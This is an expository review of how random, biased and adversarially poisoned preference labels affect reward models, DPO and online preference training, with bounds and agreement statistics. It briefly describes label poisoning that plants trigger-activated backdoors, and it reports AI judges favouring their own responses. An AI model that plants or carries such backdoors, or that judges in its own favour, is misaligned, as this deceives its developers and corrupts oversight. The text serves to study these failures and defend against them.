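# How noisy, biased and poisoned preference labels affect offline and online preference optimization

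## How preference labels train a language model, and how the labels go wrong

In preference optimization, developers take a language model that can already follow instructions and train it on pairs of responses, each labelled with which response is better. The model learns to produce more text like the preferred responses and less like the rejected ones. Developers usually collect comparisons because people find it easier to choose between two texts than to grade one on a scale. This stage of training grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and many people still call the whole stage RLHF, although the feedback now often comes from another AI model. ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3 all went through some version of this stage.

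Many of the judgements are wrong, or would look wrong to another competent judge. The effect on the finished model depends on how training uses the judgements. Offline methods learn from a fixed set of judged pairs, while online methods generate new responses during training and get a score for each one from a reward model, a judge, a person or an automatic check of the answer.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better response. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a dataset of human judgements. The prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is a 356-word numbered list of things to consider, and the other answers in 53 words that it depends on the person. The training algorithm receives only an annotator's choice between the two, without the annotator's reasons or the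 fact that other annotators disagreed about this pair.

### From a label to a changed model

To learn from such marks, an algorithm needs an assumption about how they arise. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a hidden reward $r$ and makes the chance of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference in reward:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

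Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one. When the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of winning. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The model therefore accounts for some labels that favor the worse response, mostly when the rewards are close. It doesn't account for an annotator who misclicks one time in ten even when one of the responses is gibberish.

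The older route from labels to a trained model has two stages, which Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, set out next to the newer one. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that gives a response a score. It learns by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the preference pairs, where $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters. Suppose the reward model currently scores the long necklace answer 2 points above the short one. If the label agrees, the loss is 0.13 and the pair barely changes anything. If the label says the opposite, the loss is 2.13, and the pair pulls on the score gap about seven times as hard. A flipped label therefore has the most force exactly where the model had the answer right.

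In the second stage the reward model's scores steer the policy, which is the language model in training. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, starts as a copy of a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and training looks for

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The notation $y \sim \pi_\theta$ means that the rewarded responses are sampled from the current policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the classic algorithm for optimizing this objective, limits the size of each update and trains an extra network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO, a related, later algorithm, doesn't use the extra network.

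Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, go through the derivation, which is short. For any given reward, the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and since it sums over every possible response, nobody can compute it. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

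$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry only needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains depends on nothing but the policy and the reference model. It is the implicit reward, the score that DPO in effect assigns to a response:

$$u_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

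With this score, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(u_\theta(x,y_w) - u_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The DPO loss and the reward-model loss have the same form and differ only in the reward they use. A wrong label therefore enters both losses in the same way, and random flips shrink the reward gap at the optimum in both. In DPO, the wrong label affects the policy directly, while in the two-stage route it affects the reward model, which is then used to train the policy.

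The results of preference training depend heavily on the labels. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on 14 datasets, the choice of winner and loser in each pair affected the results more than the quality of the responses did.

### What "online" can mean

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) draws the usual distinction between online methods, which train on samples from the policy as it changes, and DPO, which uses only fixed samples. This distinction covers only where the responses come from. An online method may not collect judgements of its new responses, and errors in the old labels can still matter, though people who call a method online often assume otherwise. It also matters whether the judgements reach the policy directly or through a reward model that has to generalize from them.

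| Pipeline | Do responses come from the current policy? | Does labelling go on during training? | Does a reward model stand between labels and policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | No | No | No |
| Reward model with PPO | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Iterative DPO with a reward model | Yes, in a new batch each round | Only by the reward model; the labels behind it usually stay fixed | Yes |
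| Training with a live judge or people | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | Yes | Yes, by a program that checks each answer | No |

The second row causes the most confusion. PPO with a reward model is online in the sense that it samples fresh responses throughout training. But in the comparison by Ivison and colleagues, the PPO and DPO runs started from the same preference pairs, and only a reward model trained on those pairs scored the fresh responses. If the original annotators favored long answers, the reward model will give higher scores for length in every new response, including responses longer than any the annotators saw. PPO therefore usually inherits the errors of a fixed label set. A team can prevent this by collecting new labels on the policy's recent output and retraining the reward model, but that costs money and is a separate decision from the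 choice of PPO.

Iterative DPO falls between offline and online preference optimization. In each round, the policy writes new responses, a preference model labels them, and DPO trains the policy on the new pairs. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes this kind of method as keeping pairwise supervision but applying it to responses closer to what the policy currently produces, which exposes ranking failures that a fixed set of comparisons can miss. However, the preference model learned from an earlier dataset, including its mistakes, and can repeat them in the new labels.

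When a live judge or live annotators label responses during training, each new response gets a new judgement. A random mistake therefore affects one response once, whereas a mistake in a fixed dataset can affect training again on every pass through the data. Live judging does not make a consistent bias any safer, because the judge applies it to new responses too.

Tasks with checkable answers don't need preference labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, logical reasoning and competitive programming as domains where a rule can check the answer, and writing an engaging story as a task where no rule can. The training signal can still be wrong in checkable domains, because the checker may accept a wrong answer or reject a right one.

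### The kinds of wrong label

The flip rate, ε, is the share of labels that are the opposite of the intended ones. It is a useful summary, but two datasets with the same ε can have errors in entirely different parts of the data.

Random noise does not depend on the content of the responses. It occurs, for example, when an annotator clicks the wrong button or gets tired and guesses. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) simulates it by reversing each correct label with a fixed probability ε. This is the easiest kind of error to study because the experimenter controls it completely.

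It is also not much like what people do. Real annotators go wrong more often on hard pairs, where the responses are close in quality or the prompt is vague. Gao and colleagues imitate this ambiguity-driven error by letting the better response win with probability $\sigma\big((r^*(y_w) - r^*(y_l))/\gamma\big)$, where $r^*$ is the reward they treat as the truth. Raising the temperature $\gamma$ produces more reversals, and they fall mainly on close calls. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write the same idea as an error rate ε(x) that varies from example to example. The expected training loss on an example is then

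$$(1-\varepsilon(x))\, L_{\text{right}}(x) + \varepsilon(x)\, L_{\text{wrong}}(x)$$

so a dataset with a comfortable average can still contain a region where the wrong answer dominates. The effect is visible in *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. Its automated judge matched human choices about half the time when it scored the two versions within two points of each other, and 87.0% of the time when they were more than ten points apart.

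Systematic bias favours some feature of a response. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the familiar cases: longer answers look more helpful, and fluent wrong answers beat halting right ones. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how strongly citations affected votes on a site where researchers choose between two AI answers to questions about the scientific literature. Citations that supported the text helped a response (a coefficient of 0.155), and irrelevant or contradictory ones hurt it by almost the same amount. On Search Arena, a similar site for general web questions, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters there rewarded citations almost regardless of relevance. A reward model trained on such votes will score responses higher for citations of any kind, and a larger dataset of the same sort will only make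 it more confident in doing so.

In poisoning, an adversary corrupts labels or data to change the trained model. The adversary may want generally worse behaviour or a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Because the adversary chooses where the errors go, ε is a very poor predictor of the harm.

### How often annotators and judges disagree

For years, the standard estimate was that 20 to 40% of preference labels were wrong. Gao and colleagues collected that range from papers published in 2023 and 2024. Error rates were 19 to 37% for crowd workers on a set of chat questions, 15 to about 41% for AI labellers, depending on the task, and 21 to 37% for reward models. These figures are now out of date. They describe old models and mostly easy prompts, and they do not all use the same standard for which label is correct.

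Newer measurements cover harder material. For *SciArena*, a second expert in a closely related field rejudged 400 of the pairs. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work tasks, people from the relevant occupation compared finished pieces of work, spending over an hour on each comparison. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists rated research ideas for novelty, feasibility and probability. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

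| What people compared | Agreement between people | Agreement of an AI with people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to scientific questions (Zhao and colleagues) | 82% | 65.1%, the best judge tested |
| Professional work (*GDPval*) | 71% | 66%, a purpose-trained grader |
| Research ideas (*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*) | 61% | 62 to 69%, reward models trained on scientists' ratings |
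| Rebuilt scientific figures (*ReFigBench*) | 59% | 72%, leaving out ties |
| Safety research proposals (Baig and colleagues) | 53% before discussion, 77% on the final selection | 60% on the final selection |

The rate at which two people disagree differs from ε, the rate at which each one errs. Suppose every pair has a right answer and two people each miss it independently with probability ε. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$. Agreement of 82% then means an error rate of 10%, 71% means 18%, and 61% means 27%. At an error rate of 27%, a model that always picked the better idea would match an individual vote 73% of the time. A reward model can therefore match scientists 69% of the time even when they match each other only 61% of the time, because training on many labels averages out some of the errors.

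Assuming that labelers err independently is optimistic, and for AI judges the assumption looks false. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs from 17 public sources. The judges agreed with one another 74.0% of the time and with the datasets' reference labels 66.48% of the time. If the judges erred independently, and each had at least an even chance of being right on every pair, they would agree with one another no more often than with the correct answers. So either the judges share a bias or some of the reference labels are wrong. Probably both are true, since 11 of the 17 sources take their labels from human or AI preferences. If the judges do share a bias, adding more of them to a panel will not remove it.

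### Mistake or difference of opinion

All these numbers combine misreadings with differences in taste, and training methods also treat the two alike. This matters because a method that corrects errors may be able to undo a misreading, but there is no correct label to recover when half the annotators like long answers and half don't.

*SciArena* offers two ways to distinguish careless labels from stable differences in judgement. When experts judged the same pair again after at least two weeks, they contradicted their earlier choice 6% of the time, whereas they contradicted each other 18% of the time. Carelessness alone would make these rates about equal, so most of the disagreement is stable, unless the experts simply remembered their earlier votes. Zhao and colleagues also reviewed a sample of votes from the wider community. Of the 133 votes they felt able to judge, they called 98 clearly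 reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong. By their judgement, debatable votes were about twice as common as wrong ones, though the sample is small and the reviewers run the site.

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from general chat data. Annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside cases with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned causes, often several to a pair. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in a response, which one annotator might catch and another miss, came up much less often than matters of style, in 14% and 24% of the samples respectively.

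AI judges, too, can agree about a response's qualities but disagree about how much each one matters. Cao and colleagues asked their judges about 87 separate qualities of each response, such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on an average of 85.9% of these narrower questions. On one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which was better, though all 19 found the same plan more specific. When judges picked different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy in only 64.2% of cases, and a disagreement about accuracy usually means that one judge is wrong.

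The safety researchers in *TASTE* had both problems. Some had misread a proposal the first time, and others disagreed about whether a technique would work. Agreement rose from 53% to 68% after discussion, when only judgements held with strong confidence were counted. Keeping only the pairs that also had a wide gap in scores raised it to 77%, the figure in the table.

Some annotators may have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once on a 100-point scale. One had rated the same exchange of hellos 10, 50 and 100. Another rated instructions for sabotaging a nuclear reactor's controls as maximally harmful in one wording and harmless in another. Across pairs of prompts with equivalent meaning, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

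The less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Some of that may be an artefact, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, it's a reason not to assume that the errors in careless labels cancel out.

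Published quality figures often reflect how the labels were filtered more than how well the annotators did. For HelpSteer3-Preference, a set of over 40,000 human-labelled pairs, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They computed it after keeping the three annotations per pair that agreed best and dropping pairs where those three still differed widely. Using all the annotations, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.389 on HelpSteer2 and 0.268 on MultiPref. The tasks differ somewhat, but the filtering surely explains much of the gap.

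Automatic estimates need similar care. Pan and colleagues ran error-detecting software over popular datasets. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, an early human-labelled set from Anthropic, 48% in SHP, which comes from online forums, and only 6% in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. Nobody judged the flagged examples again. Such software flags labels that clash with the pattern in the rest of the data, so it misses a bias that runs through the whole dataset. GPT-4 labels consistently, but Wang and colleagues note that it scores only 86.0% on RewardBench, a test of preference judgements, and favours its own responses.

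So a dataset with 30% disagreement differs from a clean dataset in which an experimenter has reversed 30% of the labels at random. A standard reward model does not capture this difference. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models and tested them on pairs where annotators had disagreed. The models favoured one response about as strongly as they did on pairs where everyone had agreed, even when the training data included every individual vote.

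## What the mathematics predicts for offline and online training

Random flips are a useful baseline because each pair's label has the same probability ε of being flipped. If two training methods respond differently to the same random flips, the mathematics narrows down the possible causes.

### With unlimited data, rankings survive and reward gaps shrink

Take two responses to one prompt, and let $P$ be the probability that annotators prefer the first. Then reverse each label with probability ε. The first response now carries the winning label if it won and the label stayed as it was, or if it lost and the label flipped. Adding the two cases gives

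$$P_\varepsilon = P(1-\varepsilon) + (1-P)\,\varepsilon = P + \varepsilon(1-2P)$$

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO's optimum on such labels has preference probability $P_\varepsilon$, instead of the $P$ that clean labels would give.

Suppose annotators prefer the first response 80% of the time and the flip rate ε is 20%. The observed share falls to 0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.6) = 0.68. In the Bradley-Terry model the reward gap equals the log-odds, so the gap falls from ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. The better response still ranks first, as it does for any ε below 50%, because flips at those rates move $P$ towards one half but not past it.

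How much of the gap disappears depends on how large it was:

| Clean preference | Clean reward gap | Preference after 20% flips | Reward gap after 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 53% | 0.12 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

Near a tie, the gap shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε, here 0.6. Large gaps cannot exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 at this flip rate. A response that always beats its rival therefore gets the same gap as one preferred 80% of the time under clean labels. This loss matters if one response is dangerous and the other is only dull.

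The effect on the policy can still be mild. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by exp(gap/β). With β = 0.1, the 80% preference multiplies the odds by about a million with clean labels and by about 1,900 with flipped ones, so the policy almost always gives the better response in both cases. With β = 1, the multipliers are 4 and 2.1, so the policy favors the better response noticeably less with flipped labels. A developer can recover some of the loss by lowering β, but no single β corrects all of it, because flipping compresses large gaps more than small ones.

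Label flips can still change a reward model's ranking, because the formula treats each pair separately while the model has to give each response one score that fits all its comparisons. Suppose response A is 4 points better than D, B is 1.9 points better than C, and C is 1.9 points better than D, so A beats B by 0.2. The dataset compares A with D, B with C and C with D, but never A with B. After 20% of labels are flipped, the gap between A and D shrinks to 1.32, while the two smaller gaps shrink to about 0.95 each and put B 1.91 above D. The model now ranks B above A, and more data of the same kind will not correct the error.

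Label errors do more damage when they depend on the content of the responses. If annotators reverse 60% of the labels on pairs where the worse response is longer, the same formula turns an 80% preference for the better response into 44%. With unlimited data, the model then reliably learns to prefer the worse response on those pairs.

### Why DPO and reinforcement learning share an optimum

In the idealized case, reinforcement learning doesn't remove any of these errors, even though it trains on fresh responses.

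Minimizing a reward model's loss on unlimited data with flipped labels gives a reward $r_\varepsilon$ with shrunken gaps between responses. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, run to its optimum on this reward, produces a policy $\pi_\varepsilon$, which is the reference model reweighted towards responses with high $r_\varepsilon$.

DPO trained on the same labels minimizes the same loss, with the implicit reward as the score. Every reward function has a policy whose implicit reward produces the same gaps, so the loss reaches its minimum at the same reward gaps as before. The policy with those gaps is again $\pi_\varepsilon$.

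*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) shows that RLHF and DPO both reduce to the same logistic regression on the labels when the reward (for RLHF) or the logarithm of the policy (for DPO) is linear in known features.

PPO may sample a million new responses, but the reward model grades all of them with the same shrunken gaps. So when an experiment finds that flipped labels hurt DPO and PPO differently, the cause must be something that the argument idealizes away:

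- **Finite data.** Many rewards fit a limited sample about equally well, and the two methods may settle on different ones.
- **Coverage.** The labels say nothing direct about responses far from those in the dataset, so there each method extrapolates in its own way.
- **Model class.** A small reward model and a large policy cannot represent the same set of rewards.
- **Optimization.** Developers stop both methods well short of the optimum.

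### What random flips cost in data

Label flips at rate ε shrink a difference of Δ in the clean preference probability to (1 − 2ε)Δ in the observed one, while the sampling error from $n$ labels stays at about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The error relative to the difference therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), and restoring the original precision takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

| Flip rate ε | Error grows by | Data needed for the same precision |
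|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 45% | 10 times | 100 times |

Going from clean labels to 20% flips costs less than going from 30% to 40%.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived this factor for a version of DPO whose loss corrects for a known flip rate. The correction matters here, because plain DPO converges to the shrunken gaps however much data it gets. Their analysis covers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ features, apart from normalization. The bound on the shortfall, meaning how much less reward the trained policy earns than the best one, has the form

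$$\text{shortfall} \;\lesssim\; \frac{A}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \;+\; A'\left(\frac{d}{n}\right)^{1/4}$$

where $A$ and $A'$ collect β, the range of the rewards and how well the data cover the features, and ≲ leaves out constant factors. If the sampled responses vary in every feature direction, the second term drops out. Otherwise it dominates for large $n$, and it falls slowly: 16 times as much data only halves it. Oddly, it doesn't contain ε, so with enough data this bound would hardly register the flips at all.

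Zhou and colleagues remove the slow term from the bound. They analyse the same corrected algorithm and get a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ without requiring the data to vary in every direction, so 16 times the data cuts the error bound to a quarter. The improvement comes from the size of a small stabilizing constant λ, which both proofs add to the matrix that describes the data's coverage and whose square root appears in the bound. Chowdhury and colleagues need λ to be of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, while Zhou and colleagues need only about $d/n$. The newer analysis gives a tighter guarantee but doesn't predict different behaviour from the algorithm. In the newer bound, the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) applies to the leading statistical term. This factor matches a known lower bound, so no algorithm can remove it in this setting.

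Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, arrive at the same dependence on ε from a different direction. They drop the assumption that training reaches an optimum and study a limited number of gradient steps, which is closer to how developers fine-tune language models. They also measure something else: how often, on new examples, the model gives the wrong response the higher implicit reward. In their setup the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters on a sphere, one for each correct answer. With $s$ for how tightly the clusters concentrate and $N$ for the number of examples, the error rate stays close to zero as long as

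$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+s}{s}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

With tight, well-separated clusters and many examples, the model tolerates flip rates (ε) not far below 50%. With diffuse clusters, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(s²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic factors.

Im and Li checked the pattern by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on statements expressing particular attitudes. The average representations of the two classes were 18.3 units apart for willingness to make acausal trades and 5.1 apart for a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy held up to higher flip rates for acausal trades, the better-separated attitude, and began a roughly linear decline sooner for removing safety precautions.

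This kind of accuracy measures only which response gets the higher reward, and shrinking the gap between rewards doesn't change that. A team that monitors preference accuracy could see nothing wrong with 20% of labels flipped, even though every reward gap has shrunk by at least 40%. The theory covers only single-token answers, so it's hard to say how well separated two long, similar essays would be in the same sense.

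### Coverage offline and coverability online

Everything so far concerns a fixed dataset. Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, prove matching guarantees for offline and online training, which makes their paper the closest thing the theory has to a direct comparison. They allow random flips at rate ε and, in addition, a share α of labels that come from an arbitrary bad source. (They describe the random flips through a privacy setting, because deliberately flipping some answers is a standard way to protect the people who gave them.) If the corruption comes before the random flips, the offline bound is

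$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \kappa_{\text{off}}\left(\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \alpha\right)$$

and the online bound is

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \kappa_{\text{on}}\left(\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|\,T/\delta)}{T}} + \alpha\right)$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy and $\pi^*$ is the best policy. $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the bound fails, $n$ is the number of offline pairs and $T$ is the number of online rounds, each of which adds one newly labelled pair.

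The bracketed terms in the two bounds are nearly identical. The square-root term is sampling error, which grows with random flips and shrinks with more data. The α term does not shrink with more data. If the corruption comes after the random flips, α becomes α/(1 − 2ε) in both bounds, because the algorithm scales up every label to undo the flips, including the corrupted ones. At ε = 30%, a corrupted share of 5% then enters the bounds as 12.5%.

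Offline and online training differ in the multiplier in front. Offline, $\kappa_{\text{off}}$ grows with the square root of a coverage coefficient,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

averaged over prompts. It compares the best policy with the reference model, which wrote the responses in the dataset. If the best policy always gives an answer that the reference model writes 1% of the time, $C$ is 100 and the multiplier grows tenfold. If the reference model writes that answer once in a million samples, the multiplier grows a thousandfold.

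Online, the reference model's habits matter less, since training can go and look for better responses. $\kappa_{\text{on}}$ depends on the coverability of the policy class:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \inf_{\mu}\; \sup_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \sup_{y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

Here μ is any distribution over responses, and the formula uses the one that best covers all the candidate policies. The learner doesn't need to know μ. If the class contains ten policies that each always give a different answer, the best μ is uniform over the ten answers and $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 10, even if the reference model almost never writes the best answer. The online guarantee is much better in that case. But if the best policy differs little from the reference model and the class can produce a million different answers, $C$ may be 2 while $C_{\text{cov}}$ is a million, and the offline guarantee is much better.

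Noise enters both brackets in the same way, so neither family has an advantage against random flips. A flip rate of 30% multiplies the sampling error by 2.5 in both, which widens any existing gap. For example, sampling errors of 0.08 and 0.04 become 0.20 and 0.10. Poor coverage also amplifies the effect of corrupted labels, because the coverage multiplier applies to α as well. Weng and colleagues use simpler decision problems to show that the dependence on ε and α is the best possible, apart from the multipliers.

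The comparison is limited because the offline bound uses plain reward, while the online bound uses reward minus the KL penalty. Weng and colleagues took each objective from the best earlier result and note that one can convert between them under certain conditions. The objectives differ only slightly when β is small, but subtracting one bound from the other still makes no sense.

In each round, the online algorithm samples one response from the current policy and one from the reference model, gets a new label for the pair, and refits the policy to all the labels so far. It also adds a term that pushes the policy away from what the reference model writes. PPO with a frozen reward model differs because it collects no new labels, so the coverage of the original pairs limits what it can learn, however many responses it samples. The online bound therefore applies to training in which a judge labels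 new pairs, not to PPO with a frozen reward model.

The α term holds only for algorithms that replace the usual log loss with a squared error. The log loss has no upper limit, so a single bad label can contribute any amount to it. Whether DPO's loss has a comparable guarantee is an open question.

The adversary is also weak, because chance decides which labels it controls and its choices do not depend on the other labels. The online proof also covers an adversary who reacts to past rounds, but not one who looks at the whole dataset and picks the most damaging labels to change. Zhou and colleagues allow this stronger adversary for offline training with linear rewards, and the error due to corruption rises from order α to order √α. Ignoring constants, corrupting 1% of the labels then adds an error of 0.1 instead of 0.01. The error returns to order α if the data vary in every feature direction.

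They also find that the two offline routes need different data. A reward-model pipeline can be pessimistic, which means it optimizes the lowest reward consistent with the labels. It then needs data that cover only one good policy. Standard DPO doesn't account for its uncertainty and needs data that cover every policy in the class, which is usually far more demanding. The advantage comes from pessimism, which the standard PPO objective doesn't include, rather than from having a reward model. Direct methods can get the same benefit. The offline algorithm that Weng and colleagues analyse adds one term to DPO's log ratio and needs data that cover only one policy.

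### Online learning against a corruption budget

Other work from 2026 gives the adversary a fixed budget and measures regret, the total shortfall over all rounds of learning. Regret divided by the number of rounds is the average shortfall per round.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner that gets labels from $M$ sources in every round, such as different annotators or reward models. Each source may deviate from the ideal preference probabilities by a total of ω over $T$ rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their algorithm's regret grows as

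$$\sqrt{T/M} + \omega$$

in its dependence on these quantities, and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. More sources reduce the random part, but they don't touch ω.

Ignoring the deviations can increase regret far more. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a learner that pools all labels and treats them as unbiased suffers regret of order $\omega\sqrt{T}$. With 10,000 rounds, four sources and ω = 10, this naive learner's regret is of order 1,000, compared with 60 for the algorithm that accounts for the deviations, even though ω = 10 is an average deviation of only a tenth of a percentage point per round. The naive learner explores by trying options that could still be the best given its data, and the biased labels make a bad option look like one of them. The other algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which it is still very uncertain, because a wrong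 label can do the most harm there.

Careful weighting does not protect a learner from a judge with a steady bias. If the judge favours long answers by five percentage points in every round, ω grows by 0.05 per round, and the guarantee allows an average shortfall on the order of 0.05 no matter how long training continues.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider a stronger adversary that sees each correct label before deciding whether to flip it and can flip at most $C$ in total. The learner must be given an upper limit on $C$. Regret again splits into a term that grows with $\sqrt{T}$ and a penalty proportional to $C$. The learner optimizes for its worst outcomes, which makes flips more harmful. If it optimizes the average of the worst 10% of outcomes, the leading statistical term grows by a factor of √10, about 3.2, but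 the corruption penalty grows by a factor of 10 because an adversary can concentrate the damage on those outcomes.

The penalty also grows when the preference probabilities respond only weakly to reward. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) proves that some such factor is unavoidable in a related problem, where the learner repeatedly picks an option and sees a success or a failure. If a success has probability $p$ and the adversary has budget $C$, the worst-case regret is at least proportional to $C/[p(1-p)]$. The adversary only has to use budget when a success occurs, so the same budget lasts longer when successes are rare. For a given budget, this lower bound is about 19 times as large at $p$ = 1% as at $p$ = 25%.

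### What upper bounds cannot show about large networks

An upper bound guarantees only that the damage will not exceed some level. The actual damage may be lower, so you can't tell which of two methods will do better by comparing their upper bounds.

For language models, the bounds are also far too high to be informative. Both multipliers that Weng and colleagues derive contain the factor $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards, because near-certain preferences reveal little about the exact size of a reward gap. With rewards between 0 and 5, a coverage coefficient of 100, a million labelled pairs and a policy class small enough that the logarithm in the bound is 100, the offline multiplier is at least 220,000. The bound on the shortfall is then about 2,200 with clean labels and 5,500 at a 30% flip rate, although the shortfall can never exceed 5. At realistic scales, the formula is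 therefore useful only for showing how the shortfall might vary with quantities such as the flip rate, and only if real training follows the same pattern.

The mathematical predictions may not hold for large networks. The proofs assume that the policy class contains the optimal policy and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, but developers of large networks stop training after a few passes over the data. A network with billions of parameters can also memorize individual flipped labels, and the formulas account for this only through the size of the policy class.

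In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report measurements that suggest a different curve. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 response pairs and trained much smaller reward models on those labels. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses, and the gold model scored the picks. The gain in gold reward grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for growth with $\sqrt{M}$.

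Their explanation is that $M$ comparisons can help a learner choose among at most about $M$ candidates, and the best of $M$ random draws improves roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. Noisy labels change the constant in this argument but not the shape of the curve. This agrees with a second run, where the same curve still explained 95.1% of the variance even though randomly sampling labels from the Bradley-Terry model made 33.6% of them differ from the noiseless ones.

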